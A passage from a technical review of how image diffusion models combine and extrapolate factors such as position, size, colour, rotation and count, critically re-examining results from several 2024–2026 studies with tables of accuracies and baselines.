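where $q$ runs over all patches of that size from all places in all training images. The denoiser finds the training patches that resemble the pixel's surroundings and averages their central pixels. Pixels that are far apart can follow different training images, so the result is a mosaic.

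In the simplest example, the training set contains one black image and one white image. A perfect denoiser would reproduce only those two. The local denoiser with 3 by 3 patches can generate a vast number of black and white patterns, and in all of them each pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it.

The theory predicts individual images, so it is unusually easy to test. Kamb and Ganguli gave the same starting noise to their formula and to trained networks, then compared the finished images pixel by pixel. They took only the patch size from the trained networks, and it shrinks as the noise decreases. Across pictures of digits, clothing, small objects and faces, the median $r^2$ was between 0.89 and 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. The abstract gives slightly higher figures for some datasets, with medians of 0.94 to 0.96 for the best case on each. For U-Nets trained on faces, a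 version that keeps patches at their original location fitted better. The theory also reproduced mistakes such as trousers with three legs, which arise because distant parts of the image cannot affect each other at late steps.

The fit is weaker for a U-Net with attention layers, which let distant parts of an image influence each other. The median $r^2$ there was 0.77 on small photographs, compared with 0.48 for a denoiser that only memorises.

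The cause of the locality is disputed. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* traces it to correlations between pixels in the training images rather than to the convolutional architecture. According to the survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), a simple linear filter computed from those correlations predicts the behavior of trained networks better than several recent theories, and the most accurate analytical model so far uses Kamb and Ganguli's formula with locality derived from the data.

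In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) found neither explanation sufficient. They trained variants of a U-Net on the same 1,000 photographs of faces. The standard version, which shrinks the image three times, produced new and fairly realistic faces. With one more shrinking stage, the network mostly copied its training images, and with one fewer, it produced badly distorted faces. Reducing the number of channels made the faces blurry, although each pixel still depended on a neighbourhood of the same size. The 2024 results with bumps may also be partly due to the single U-Net design used.

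Patches and superposition are both ways of reusing training images. In the patch theory, one of the training patches determines each pixel, so each part of the picture can look right even if the whole doesn't. In superposition, the decoder adds memorized training images together, so the parts look wrong as well.

In Kamb and Ganguli's patch theory, a denoiser that can move patches around can assemble a bump in a held-out square from patches of bumps elsewhere. If each patch has to stay where it was in training, this is impossible near the centre of a wide hole. The circles that Deschenaux and colleagues obtained in a 38-pixel gap fit the version in which patches can move. But the theory does not cover conditions like "draw the bump at (16, 16)", and a patch from the interior of the canvas contains no information about its location. So it may explain how a network can draw at an unfamiliar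 position, but not how it finds the requested one.

### From decoders back to diffusion models

The 2024 NeurIPS paper presented factorized representations as the basis for composition. In the decoder study, Liang and colleagues withdraw part of that claim. Separate codes for x and y are not sufficient for composition, whether researchers supply them or the network learns them. Liang and colleagues now attribute the success of stripe training in diffusion models to the pixel-level components it creates.

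The evidence that separate codes are insufficient is strong, because one clear counterexample would be enough and the paper provides several. The paper also calls pixel-level components necessary, but it does not show this. Both of its remedies produced stripes and worked, but another method might work without stripes.

The 2024 geometry does not show whether the diffusion model had such components. Orthogonal directions for x and y could come from stripes across the canvas or from a more abstract code, and the tests treated each layer's activity as one long list of numbers, ignoring where on the canvas it occurred. Mapping the activity for a fixed x back onto the canvas would show whether it forms a stripe.

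A decoder is a fair model of a diffusion network's task at high noise, when only the condition shows where the bump belongs, so the decoder's failure could easily carry over to this stage. At later steps, however, the diffusion model also receives its own partly denoised image as input. If the early steps leave faint traces of several bumps, later steps may strengthen one and remove the rest, so the final image can contain a single bump in the wrong place where a decoder would draw three. Liang and colleagues note that their group's diffusion models had produced similar errors, but they list diffusion models among the systems that still need testing.

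In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, Bradley (2025) trained diffusion models on computer-drawn scenes from CLEVR with one to three objects, then asked for more objects at stated locations. A model given a grid over the image, with each object marked in its cell, could handle up to seven objects. A model given a list of coordinates could handle only three, despite having the same training images and basic network. These limits are generous, since a model only had to succeed some of the time at each number.

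An image-shaped condition was not enough by itself. A model whose grid marked only one randomly chosen object per training image could not reliably place more than two objects. Bradley then changed the architecture so that each part of the image depended only on nearby pixels and conditions. With the same training data and the same incomplete labels, this change raised the limit from two objects to nine, and from three to nine for the model with the list.

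Drawing more objects is a different task from combining an x and a y. It may be easier, because each object can have its own part of the canvas, while both coordinates of a bump determine the same few pixels. Still, the grid helps Bradley's model in roughly the same way that the stripe filters help the decoder. Both specify what to draw in the layout of the image, so the network does not have to learn to convert abstract coordinates into that layout.

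## 2024 to 2026: how many combined examples a model needs

A network that encodes x and y separately still needs some images that combine them to learn how they go together. In the 2024 experiments, a diffusion model trained only on single stripes tended to leave out one stripe when asked to generate two that cross. Between 2024 and 2026, three research groups tried to measure how many combined images a model needs, first with bumps and stripes and later with coloured shapes and rendered scenes.

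### Thinning out the bumps

In 2024, Liang and colleagues trained a model on single stripes and bumps. It drew bumps in the held-out cross with up to 70% accuracy, where the nearest-value baseline would score about 26%. They then found that models trained with only 20% of the bumps did about as well as models trained with all of them. They concluded that a model trained on a full range of stripes needs only a few combined examples.

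But 20% is still about 13,400 bumps, 13 times the number of whole-number positions on the entire canvas. At the standard spacing of 0.1 pixels, each axis has 320 positions, and the held-out band removes 61 of them. The other 259 gave 259² = 67,081 bumps before any were discarded. If the researchers discarded bumps at random, every square pixel of the training area still contained about 20, and a discarded bump typically had an almost identical neighbour that remained.

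Each value of x in the thinned set still occurred with about 52 different values of y. The set therefore contained nearly the same information as the full one and, unsurprisingly, accuracy barely changed. Finding the smallest number of examples that works would require thinning much further, to a handful of bumps per column.

### Partial crossings at the image rim

An appendix experiment tested a much weaker kind of combined example, single-stripe images in which a second stripe centred just outside the canvas still darkens the border. With $\sigma=1$, a stripe has about 10% of its maximum darkness three pixels from its centre. An image meant to show only a vertical stripe at x = 16 can therefore also contain a faint horizontal stripe along one edge.

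Liang and colleagues trained one model with these rim images and one without them. Neither training set included a crossing in the middle of the canvas. The model trained without rim images did poorly wherever two stripes should meet, while the other generated crossings at least as accurately as the mixed model from the main experiment, which had been trained on many full crossings.

The rim images show two lines together for every column and every row, but only at the border, and the model generalized from these to the rest of the canvas. Crossed stripes require little generalization because the lines simply add. The rim set is also larger than it sounds. At the standard spacing, a three-pixel-wide strip along one side of the canvas contains 30 × 320 = 9,600 labelled images, though many are nearly identical.

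### How the requirement grows with the canvas

Liang and colleagues also measured how the amount of data has to grow with the size of the problem. They trained models on canvases of different widths $N$, holding out a square in the centre with 20% of the bumps, and looked for the smallest training set that brought accuracy to 60%. If the required number of images $D$ grows as $N^p$, then

$$\log D = p\,\log N + \text{constant}$$

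and the points lie on a straight line with slope $p$ when both axes are logarithmic. With bumps alone, the points roughly followed a line of slope 2. With stripes added, they roughly followed a line of slope 1. Doubling the width of the canvas thus quadrupled the data requirement for bumps alone, but only doubled it when the training set included stripes.

A network that needs a fixed number of bumps per square pixel would show quadratic growth, because the bumps stay the same size as the canvas grows. Linear growth is more informative, because it means the number of images per square pixel falls as the canvas gets larger. A network that learns rows and columns separately would show linear growth.

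The paper calls these gains exponential, but the measured gain is about $N$-fold. An exponential gain could appear only if the number of factors grew, and all of these experiments had two factors.

A model may also be able to reach the 60% threshold without any composition. The paper's general definition of accuracy covers positions across the whole canvas. If that definition applies here, a model could fail everywhere in the held-out square and still score 80%. The experiment would then show that stripes help a network learn where to put bumps, which is useful but is a different ability from composition.

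### Seven bumps per column

The 2025 decoder study, in which decoders trained only on bumps failed at new combinations, repeated the comparison with a threshold of 90%. When Liang and colleagues trained the decoder only on stripes, it drew crossed stripes in a held-out corner, although it had never seen a combined image. These looked like plus signs because no training image showed that two coordinates should produce a bump. As the researchers added bumps from outside the corner to the training data, the decoder began to draw proper bumps inside it.

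The training set needed $2N$ stripes and about $7N$ bumps. For a 28-pixel canvas, that is 56 stripes and about 196 bumps, or about 252 images. This is much better evidence than the 2024 thinning experiment that a model needs only a few combined examples, because each column needs only about seven bumps.

In a decoder trained on stripes and 50 bumps, first-layer units respond along an entire row or column, and later-layer units respond only around a single point. The number of bumps needed grows with $N$, which suggests that the network needs training examples of each row and column in several combinations. One might expect a fixed number of bumps to be enough for a canvas of any size, because the later layers only have to learn to darken crossings, as with the stripe filters.

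With bumps alone, the amount of data required grew roughly as $N^3$, so doubling the canvas width would multiply it by eight. This is faster than the growth in area, so the decoder needed more closely spaced bumps on larger canvases. The cubic growth is hard to interpret because decoders trained only on bumps fail in the held-out region. They could reach 90% only if the score also counted positions outside that region and the region was small. The cubic curve would then measure how much data a decoder needs to place bumps at all, and the comparison with stripes would exaggerate how much data stripes save in learning to compose.

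| | 2024 diffusion model | 2025 decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy threshold | 60% | 90% |
| Growth with bumps alone | about $N^2$ | about $N^3$ |
| Growth with stripes added | about $N$ | about $N$ |
| Label for a missing coordinate | a position outside the canvas | −1 |
| Result of training on stripes alone | usually one stripe, the other missing | both stripes, crossed |

The two studies agree that stripes make the requirement grow linearly. They disagree about whether a network can cross stripes without any combined example.

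### Why the decoder could cross stripes by itself

One difference is the label for a missing coordinate. The decoder study gave every vertical stripe a y-coordinate of −1. If the encoding is a narrow bell curve over 28 units, a curve centred at −1 lies mostly outside their range, so their values are close to zero. The input for (16, 16) is then close to the sum of two inputs from training, one for the vertical stripe at 16 and one for the horizontal stripe at 16. In this case superposition gives the right answer, although it spoils bumps.

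The diffusion model had no such silent label. In its 44 by 44 label square, a vertical stripe at 16 might have the label (16, 38). The sines and cosines in the code for 38 are as strong as those for any visible position, so the model had to learn that a whole range of y-codes means "no horizontal stripe". When it received (16, 16), both codes were familiar, but each had always been paired with the code for an off-canvas position.

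The method of generation may also matter, because a diffusion model, unlike a decoder, works from a partly denoised image. During stripes-only training, these images never contained more than one stripe. Once one stripe begins to appear, the model may treat any trace of a second as noise and remove it.

The rim experiment fits this second explanation well, because adding pictures with two visible lines was enough to fix the problem. But it does not rule out the first, because removing the rim images also left a gap between the labels for visible and invisible stripes. Training the diffusion model with the decoder's labels would distinguish the two explanations. The studies also used different held-out regions and very different numbers of images. At the standard spacing, the 2024 label square can hold up to 76,800 single-stripe images, compared with 56 for a 28-pixel decoder.

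### More combinations or more copies

In the bump experiments, each combination of x and y gave exactly one image, so adding images always meant adding combinations. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026), Sethi, Zeng and colleagues varied the number of images and the number of combinations separately. They used the Visual Generative Lab, their framework for training diffusion models from scratch on simple computer drawings with known factor values.

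The main test used four shapes and eight colours, which make 32 combinations. Each model was trained on 8, 16 or 24 of these, with 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 images in total, so the number of images per combination ranged from 208 to 1,875. Each model then generated the combinations left out of its training, and an image counted as correct only if both shape and colour were right.

At each total number of images, accuracy rose with the number of combinations, even though each combination then had fewer images. Adding images of the same combinations did not consistently improve accuracy. With 10,000 images and 24 combinations, the models drew all eight missing combinations correctly every time.

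The extra images in this experiment were close to copies, because each showed the same object in the centre of the canvas with slight random changes in colour and noise. More varied images might have helped more.

Sethi and colleagues made sure that every colour and every shape appeared at least once in training. In the smallest training set, which has eight combinations and eight colours, each colour therefore appears with exactly one shape. If every red object is a square, the label "red" could refer to the colour alone or to red squares, and the training data don't distinguish the two. Training only on bumps along the diagonal of the canvas creates the same problem, because each horizontal position appears with only one vertical position.

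### Thresholds for colour and shape

Sethi and colleagues then varied the number of shapes and colours, keeping the total at about 15,000 images. The table gives the accuracy on missing combinations, with the average number of colours per shape in brackets.

| Shapes and colours | 25% of combinations in training | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 shapes, 8 colours | 38.4% (2) | 89.6% (4) | 100% (6) |
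| 8 shapes, 8 colours | 42.0% (2) | 100% (4) | 100% (6) |
| 4 shapes, 16 colours | 59.1% (4) | 100% (8) | 100% (12) |
| 8 shapes, 16 colours | 100% (4) | 100% (8) | 100% (12) |

When each shape appeared with two colours, accuracy was around 40%. With four colours it ranged from 59% to 100%, and with six or more it was always 100%. The same percentage of combinations can thus be enough for a large grid but not a small one. A quarter of the combinations gave 38.4% accuracy on the smallest grid and 100% on the largest.

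Accuracy also varied with the number of shapes each colour appeared with. In the four results at four colours per shape, accuracy was 59.1% with one shape per colour, 89.6% on one grid and 100% on another with two, and 100% with four. It was also 100% in every case where each colour appeared with at least three shapes. A model probably needs to see each shape with several colours and each colour with several shapes.

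These thresholds are approximate. Five of the twelve results come from a single training run, and the 38.4% is an average over three runs with a standard deviation just as large. Sethi and colleagues found that the logarithm of the number of colours per shape accounted for 62% of the variation in accuracy and the logarithm of the total number of combinations for 60%, but twelve results are too few to tell which is the better predictor.

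The choice of combinations seems to matter less. For four shapes and eight colours at 50%, Sethi and colleagues drew five random sets of training combinations. Four gave 100% accuracy and one gave 87.5%, a smaller spread than when they retrained on a single set with different random starts.

About six colours per shape is close to the decoder's seven bumps per column. This may be a coincidence, because the tasks and accuracy thresholds differ and the decoder also had stripes for every row and column. Still, both numbers are far below the 52 values of y per x that remained in the 2024 "20%" experiment.

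### Other pairs of factors

Sethi and colleagues ran similar tests on eight pairs of factors. The table shows how often the models got the named factor right in missing combinations.

| Pair | Factor scored | 25% of combinations in training | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and size | size | 46.3% | 96.0% | 99.7% |
| Position and shape | shape | 12.9% | 54.6% | 100% |
| Position and rotation | rotation | 5.6% | 73.8% | 100% |
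| Colour and count | count | 38.2% | 37.7% | 97.4% |
| Size and shape | size | 26.2% | 50.5% | 72.3% |
| Shape and count | shape | 13.3% | 13.7% | 10.0% |
| Shape and count | count | 69.6% | 83.7% | 46.4% |

In the position-size pair, the models placed objects almost perfectly even at 25%, and their errors were in size. The grid had 20 positions and five sizes, so at 25% each size appeared at roughly five positions. An object fails the size test if its radius is off by more than about 5%, so some of the failures at 25% may be near misses.

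The main colour-shape test fixed the total number of images, but these runs used the same number of images for each combination, so models trained on more combinations also had more images and more training steps. This could partly explain the rise from 46.3% to 99.7%. But undertraining is unlikely to be the main cause, because the models at 25% already scored 99.3% on the combinations they had trained on.

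Size and shape combine less easily, perhaps because the same size value produces a different outline for each shape. At 75%, two thirds of the size errors came from triangles with a radius of 12 pixels, which the models drew about 8% too large.

Shape and count is the only pair in which neither factor improved with more combinations. At 75%, the objects in 79% of the images touched and merged into a single blob that matched none of the shapes. Objects merge easily in this layout because they are ten pixels wide and stand in a row with gaps of only 2.5 pixels. The gaps cannot be the only cause, because the models reached 97.4% on the colour-count images, which used circles in the same layout.

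The small size of the grid may also matter. Four shapes and three trained counts make only 12 combinations. Sethi and colleagues added combinations so that every value appeared, which raised the nominal 25% and 50% settings to 50% and 58%, or six and seven combinations. The 75% setting had about nine. Variety therefore hardly changed between the three settings, and no shape could appear with more than three counts. Shape and count may be a hard pair, but this experiment added too little variety to show that more does not help.

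### Scenes with several objects

In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) studied missing combinations in more complex images and got less encouraging results. They rendered scenes of simple solid objects and paired factors with ten values each, giving 100 combinations per pair. The pairs were the colour of a sphere and the colour of a cube; the colour and number of spheres; and a sphere's colour and its direction from a brown reference sphere.

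The researchers removed combinations along diagonals of the ten-by-ten grid. Each diagonal contains every value once, so removing one, three, five or eight diagonals leaves each value paired with nine, seven, five or two values on the other axis. They kept the total number of images about the same as they removed combinations, and repeated the test with totals from 10,000 to 100,000.

Accuracy on the missing combinations fell as more diagonals were removed, for all three pairs and at every total. It fell least for pairs of colours and most sharply for colour with direction. When half of the combinations were missing, the models' wrong colours were mostly similar to the correct ones, and their wrong counts were typically off by one. Their wrong directions were scattered over many angles, although each direction had appeared with five colours in training. For colours and shapes, Sethi and colleagues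 had found 100% accuracy on an eight-by-eight grid with only four partners per value. The number of partners a model needs therefore depends heavily on which factors are combined.

The format of the condition may explain some of this difficulty. Jeong and colleagues gave each direction as one of ten unrelated labels, so the models had to learn from the images which directions are neighbours.

Larger training sets improved accuracy on missing combinations in the scenes of Jeong and colleagues, whereas extra images of the same combinations made no consistent difference in the colour-shape test. This may be because Jeong and colleagues place objects at random positions, so each extra image of, say, a red sphere and a blue cube shows a new arrangement. Even with ten times as many images, accuracy still fell as more combinations were left out of training.

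Jeong and colleagues found the same decline with ten kinds of realistic object, such as dogs, bicycles and laptops. Each scene contained two objects, placed at varying distances and often partly hidden. When they asked for a pair missing from the training data, the model often drew only one object or got the second one wrong. The first combinations they removed from the training data included pairs of identical objects, such as two laptops.

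## 2026: how far models get beyond the training range

In the Visual Generative Lab, Sethi and colleagues tested models on combinations missing from the training data, though each factor value had appeared there. They also trained models on one factor at a time and requested values missing from the training data, some between trained values and some outside their range. These runs bear on how wide a gap a model can fill and how far past its last trained value it can go, which the 2024 experiments left open.

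### Four factors, one at a time

Each image is 64 by 64 pixels. Depending on the experiment, it shows a circle of a given size, a circle at a given position, an arrow at a given angle, or a given number of small circles. Each training set has 10,000 images spread evenly over the trained values, which gives 625 images for each size but only about ten for each position.

| Factor | Trained values | Test values outside the range | What counts as correct |
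|---|---|---|---|
| Size | radii of 5, 6, … 20 pixels | radii of 1–4 and 21–30 pixels | overlap of at least 0.90 with the correct circle |
| Position | 32 by 32 grid, from −18 to 18 pixels around the centre | 320 positions, 4.6 or 5.8 pixels outside the grid | centre within 2 pixels |
| Rotation | every degree from 45° to 315° | the other 89 whole degrees | angle within 5° |
| Count | 2 to 7 circles | 0, 1, 8 and 9 circles | exact number |

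The overlap score for size is the area the two circles share divided by the total area they cover. For circles with the same centre and radii $r_1<r_2$, it equals $(r_1/r_2)^2$, so a score of 0.90 corresponds to a radius error of about 5%.

The standard model is a transformer denoiser with 22 million parameters. It splits each image into 1,024 patches of 2 by 2 pixels and receives the requested value as an extra vector placed before the patches. Sethi and colleagues trained it for 1,000 passes over the data. They used 3,000 passes for count because after 1,000 the models drew even the trained counts correctly only 70% of the time. They generated 20 images for each requested value and repeated the training from three random starts, or ten for rotation.

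The table gives the average accuracy and, for values outside the training range, the standard deviation over runs. The last two columns show what the nearest-value baseline would score on the same tests.

| Factor | Trained values | Between trained values | Outside the range | Baseline, between | Baseline, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 100% | 96.8% | 51.5% ± 7.5 | about 70% | 7.1% |
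| Position | 100% | 97.4% | 29.7% ± 16.8 | 100% | 0% |
| Rotation | 100% | 100% | 68.0% ± 28.9 | 100% | 11.2% |
| Count | 100% | no test | 52.5% ± 34.5 | no test | 0% |

### Which scores show real interpolation

For position and rotation, the high scores between trained values don't show whether the models interpolate, because a baseline that only recalls trained values scores 100%, slightly better than the position model. Trained positions are 1.16 pixels apart, so a point midway between them is at most 0.8 pixels from a trained one, and the test allows an error of 2 pixels. Angles midway between whole degrees are half a degree from a trained angle, and the test allows an error of 5°.

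The average error for rotation also doesn't distinguish correct arrows from recalled ones. The scoring program compares each arrow with templates at whole degrees, so when the target is 60.5°, it measures an error of half a degree for both a perfect arrow and one recalled at 61°. The model's average error of 0.54° is compatible with either result.

Size is a better test because the allowed error shrinks with the circle. The recall baseline is off by half a pixel at each in-between radius. This is less than 3% of a 19.5-pixel radius, so the baseline passes there, but it is 9% of a 5.5-pixel radius, so it fails. It also fails at 6.5, 7.5 and 8.5 pixels, at least. The model failed on only 3.2% of its images across all 15 in-between radii. Even if every failure fell on those four radii, it still drew them correctly 88% of the time. The model therefore does interpolate size, though across a gap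 of only one pixel.

Sethi and colleagues also trained arrow models on other, harder sets of angles, some of them much sparser, with one run per set. The baseline figures below follow from the spacing and range of the trained angles.

| Trained angles | Average error midway between them | Baseline error midway | Accuracy outside the range | Baseline outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45° to 315°, every 1° (ten runs) | 0.54° | 0.5° | 68.0% | 11% |
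| 30° to 329°, every 1° | 0.53° | 0.5° | 100% | 17% |
| 90° to 269°, every 1° | 0.51° | 0.5° | 45.9% | 6% |
| 90° to 255°, every 15° | 2.4° | 7.5° | 22.8% | 5% |
| 45° to 285°, every 30° | 2.6° | 15° | 14.7% | 8% |
| 90° to 240°, every 30° | 3.1° | 15° | 8.2% | 5% |
| 30° to 300°, every 30° | 10.6° | 15° | 11.2% | 11% |

Two of the three models trained at 30° intervals drew arrows midway between trained angles with an average error of about 3°. Reproducing the nearest trained angle would give an error of 15°, so these two models had learned something about how arrows turn. The third model's average error was 10.6°, but it was measured on only nine midway angles, so one badly wrong angle could account for most of it.

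Sparse training reduced accuracy much more outside the training range than inside it. For models trained from 45° upwards, accuracy outside that range fell from 68.0% when trained at 1° intervals to 14.7% at 30° intervals. The sparse range also ends earlier, at 285°, which leaves more difficult angles to test. But even within 10° of its trained range, the sparse model scored 70.5%, compared with an average of 99.2% for the ten dense runs.

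### Size, radius by radius

Models have a fairly sharp limit outside the training range, which an average over all radii there doesn't show. Sethi and colleagues count a model as successful at a radius if at least half of its images at that radius pass.

| Requested radius | Runs that succeed, out of three |
|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 0 |
| 2 pixels | 1 |
| 3 and 4 pixels | 3 |
| 21 to 24 pixels | 3 |
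| 25 pixels | 2 |
| 26 pixels | 1 |
| 27 to 30 pixels | 0 |

The models therefore reach about four pixels above the trained range and two below it. The nearest-value baseline passes only at a radius of 21 pixels, because a circle of radius 20 has an overlap of 0.83 with one of radius 22. In proportion, the models go further at the small end, where a radius of 3 is 40% below the smallest trained value. The pass mark is also strict there, because a circle of radius 3 covers about 28 pixels and an area error of three pixels is enough to fail.

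Beyond the training range, the models still respond to the request. Their circles overlap the correct circle more than the baseline's do at every radius except 1, where the models draw nothing. Very large circles start to look square.

In single runs with other training ranges, the limit moved with the training data. A model trained on radii of 9 to 16 pixels succeeded from 5 to 18, and one trained on 11 to 26 succeeded from 7 to at least 32. A circle of radius 30 nearly touches the edge of the canvas, but that probably doesn't explain the limit, since the same architecture can draw circles that large.

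The overall score of 51.5% depends heavily on the largest radius tested. In another set of runs with the same number of images and about the same amount of training, Sethi and colleagues tested radii only up to 25 pixels, and accuracy outside the training range was 77.6%. The radius at which a model starts to fail is more useful than either percentage.

### Position and count

For position, accuracy was 49% at 4.6 pixels outside the trained square and 11% at 5.8 pixels. The models often drew the circle too far inwards, just outside the trained square, and sometimes drew an extra fragment or several circles. This differs slightly from recall, which would leave the circle on the edge of the square.

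The three count runs gave different results. One correctly left the canvas empty when asked for 0 circles but failed at 1, 8 and 9. Another was usually right at 1, 8 and 9 but drew one to three circles when asked for 0. With four test values and three runs, the average of 52.5% is a poor predictor of a fourth run's result.

These models also had an easy layout, with circles of radius 4 pixels on a grid that left 7 pixels of free space between neighbours. In most of their additional experiments, Sethi and colleagues used circles twice as large at random positions and trained for a third as long. Those models drew only 55% of the trained counts correctly, and about 15% of those outside the range. One cannot learn much about extrapolation from a model that has not mastered the trained counts. Jeong and colleagues also found counting the hardest of their tasks to learn from small datasets, even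 when training covered every count from one to ten.

Drawing more objects than in training may not be the main obstacle. One of Bradley's models went from three objects in training to seven, but it received each object's location, so it did not have to produce an arrangement from a count alone.

### Ten rotation runs with different outcomes

Few of the ten rotation runs were close to the average of 68.0%. All ten had the same training data and settings, and they performed almost identically on trained angles, with average errors between 0.24° and 0.37°. Outside the trained range, their results split into three groups.

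| Runs | Average error outside the range | Accuracy outside the range | Typical result near 0° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5° to 1.9° | 99.9% to 100% | correct arrows |
| 3 | 8° to 15° | 32% to 63% | arrows, but often at the wrong angle |
| 3 | 43° to 59° | 37% to 53% | X-shaped blobs |

When asked for an arrow at 10°, one of the successful runs drew arrows at 13° or 14°, and one of the middling runs drew them at 22° to 24°. The middling and worst runs have nearly the same average accuracy, about 46% and 48%, although the worst runs don't even draw an arrow near 0°. With a 5° tolerance, an arrow 12° off and a shapeless blob count equally as failures.

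*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes a similar split in networks that learned to add numbers and then had to add longer ones. Some runs succeeded and others failed, and their average performance changed smoothly with network size even where the most common outcome changed abruptly. Reporting how often runs succeed and, separately, how well the successful runs do is more informative than reporting the average. For the arrows, four of the ten runs succeeded almost perfectly, but with so few runs, the 95% interval for the true success rate is about 17% to 69%.

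Depending on which three of these ten runs are picked, their average ranges from 37% to 100%. Most of the study's comparisons between model designs use three runs or fewer, so a difference of 10 or 20 points in rotation accuracy may be due to chance.

Another problem with calling this test extrapolation is that angles run in a circle. An angle of 0° lies outside the training interval from 45° to 315°, but it is halfway between the trained angles of 315° and 45°. The test also resembles filling a 90° gap with trained angles on both sides, whereas a circle of radius 25 has trained sizes on only one side.

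The condition supports both descriptions. It gives the angle as a sine and a cosine, which are the same at 0° and 360°, so the gap lies between the two ends of the trained range. The sines of the missing angles all occur in training, but their cosines are above 0.71, the largest trained cosine, and rise to 1.

The missing arc can be seen as a wide gap in the training range. In 2025, Liang and colleagues trained a convolutional decoder that drew a faded mixture of two digits in a gap of 40°, whereas four of the transformer runs drew correct arrows across more than twice that width. The experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the better result to any one difference between the networks. The runs with other trained ranges suggest that a wider arc is harder to fill, since accuracy was 100% with 61° missing and 45.9% with 181° missing. But the model with the widest gap scored 73.3% on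 angles within 45° of its trained range, which is well inside the spread of the ten main runs.

### Comparing factors at the same relative distance

By the overall scores, the models extrapolate best on rotation, and they do slightly worse on size than on count. However, the test values lie at very different distances from the training data. The missing angles are at most 45° from the trained range, a sixth of its 270° width, while the largest test radius is ten pixels from a range only 15 pixels wide.

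To compare the factors fairly, Sethi and colleagues divided each value's distance outside the range by the width of the range:

$$\delta=\frac{\text{distance outside the trained range}}{\text{width of the trained range}}$$

| $\delta$ | Size | Position | Rotation | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.07 | 100% | – | 95.6% | – |
| 0.07 to 0.14 | 100% | 48.8% | 51.5% | – |
| 0.14 to 0.17 | – | 11.5% | 43.7% | – |
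| 0.17 to 0.25 | 72.5% | – | – | 55.0% |
| 0.25 to 0.45 | 44.2% | – | – | 50.0% |
| 0.45 to 0.67 | 0% | – | – | – |

A dash means that no test value falls in that interval. At equal relative distance, the ranking changes and size does best. All three size runs were perfect wherever they can be compared with rotation. Position is still weakest, although its pass mark is more lenient than rotation's (2 pixels is 5.6% of the trained range for position, and 5° is 1.9% of the range for rotation).

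The comparison between size and position still depends on the unit. In pixels, their limits are similar. A circle of radius 24 extends four pixels beyond the largest trained one, and position accuracy falls to about half at 4.6 pixels beyond the trained range. Sethi and colleagues repeated the experiments at 128 by 128 pixels with larger ranges. Size accuracy was about the same, and position models reached further in pixels but about equally far in proportion to the image. This favours relative distance over pixels as the measure, but it doesn't show whether the width of the trained range or the width of the image sets the scale, because both increased together.

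### More images, larger models, guidance and latent space

Sethi and colleagues trained the standard model on 10,000, 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 images for roughly the same number of steps. On the narrower set of test values, accuracy outside the training range was 75–80% for size, 68–74% for position, 64–88% for rotation and 13–18% for count. These differences were no larger than the variation between runs.

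The extra images repeated the trained values with different colours and noise. For the arrows they were exact copies, because that dataset has no random variation. The extra images therefore gave the network no new information about how the picture changes with the factor. The sparse arrow runs are consistent with this, since accuracy fell both between and beyond the trained angles when training covered fewer distinct angles. Similarly, adding distinct combinations of factors had helped, but adding copies had not.

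A larger network and a change to latent space gave mixed results outside the range:

| Model | Size | Position | Rotation | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 22 million parameters | 51.5% | 29.7% | 68.0% | 52.5% |
| Larger, 306 million parameters | 44.5% | 42.5% | 62.0% | 72.1% |
| Latent space, 16 patches | 7.1% | 0% | 21.2% | 48.8% |
| Nearest-value baseline | 7.1% | 0% | 11.2% | 0% |

A network with 14 times as many parameters had higher average scores for position and count and lower ones for size and rotation. The position and count scores vary by about 20 points between runs, so the gains are uncertain. One of the three larger rotation models collapsed near 0°, as did three of the ten small ones. The larger network also scored lower on sizes between the trained ones, at 85.3% compared with 96.8% for the small network, which is closer to the score that recall would give.

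Many large image generators work in a latent space, where the diffusion model denoises images compressed by a separately trained autoencoder. In the standard setup, this compression reduced the transformer's input from 1,024 patches to 16, and accuracy on size and position fell to exactly the baseline level.

The small number of patches accounts for at least part of the loss. With 64 patches, the latent model reached 36.1% on size but only 18.5% on rotation. At 128 by 128 pixels, a latent model with 64 patches did about as well as the pixel models on size (47.5% against 46.8%) and position (72.2% against 73.3%). On rotation it scored 13.7%, close to the weakest of three pixel runs. Each of these latent results comes from a single run, which can be misleading, as the ten arrow runs show.

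The last change was classifier-free guidance, a common way to make a model follow its condition more closely. During training, the program hides the condition from the network for some of the images, here 10%. During generation, the network estimates the noise twice, with and without the condition, and the program exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)+s\left[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\right]$$

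The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for a hidden condition and $s$ for the guidance scale. At $s=1$ the formula gives the ordinary conditional estimate.

In one run on size, guidance scales up to 4 raised the upper limit from a radius of 22 to 24 pixels. The standard model already reached 24 without guidance, so guidance only closed this run's 2-pixel gap, which may have come from hiding conditions during training. At scales of 10 and above, accuracy outside the training range stayed below 10%. Deschenaux and colleagues had also obtained intermediate attribute values with classifier-free guidance, but they accepted any intermediate value rather than requesting an exact one.

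The limits also persisted in more varied images. With textured backgrounds and shading, size accuracy outside the training range fell from 77.3% to 56.9% on the narrower test. Position and count accuracy barely changed, and rotation accuracy rose by 20 points, which was within its usual spread.

### The 2024 finding of poor interpolation

Liang and colleagues concluded in their NeurIPS paper that diffusion models interpolate poorly, yet the 2026 models score 97% or more between trained values. Differences between the tests explain most of this disagreement. The table gives the distance from the middle of the gap to the nearest trained value, divided by the error that the pass mark allows. If the result is below 1, a model can pass everywhere in the gap by reproducing the nearest trained value.

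| Test | Network | Width of gap | Middle to nearest trained value | Allowed error | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed stripes, 2024 | U-Net | about 6 pixels | 3.1 pixels | under 1 pixel | 3.1 | low accuracy |
| Position, 2026 | transformer | 1.16 pixels | 0.8 pixels | 2 pixels | 0.4 | 97.4% |
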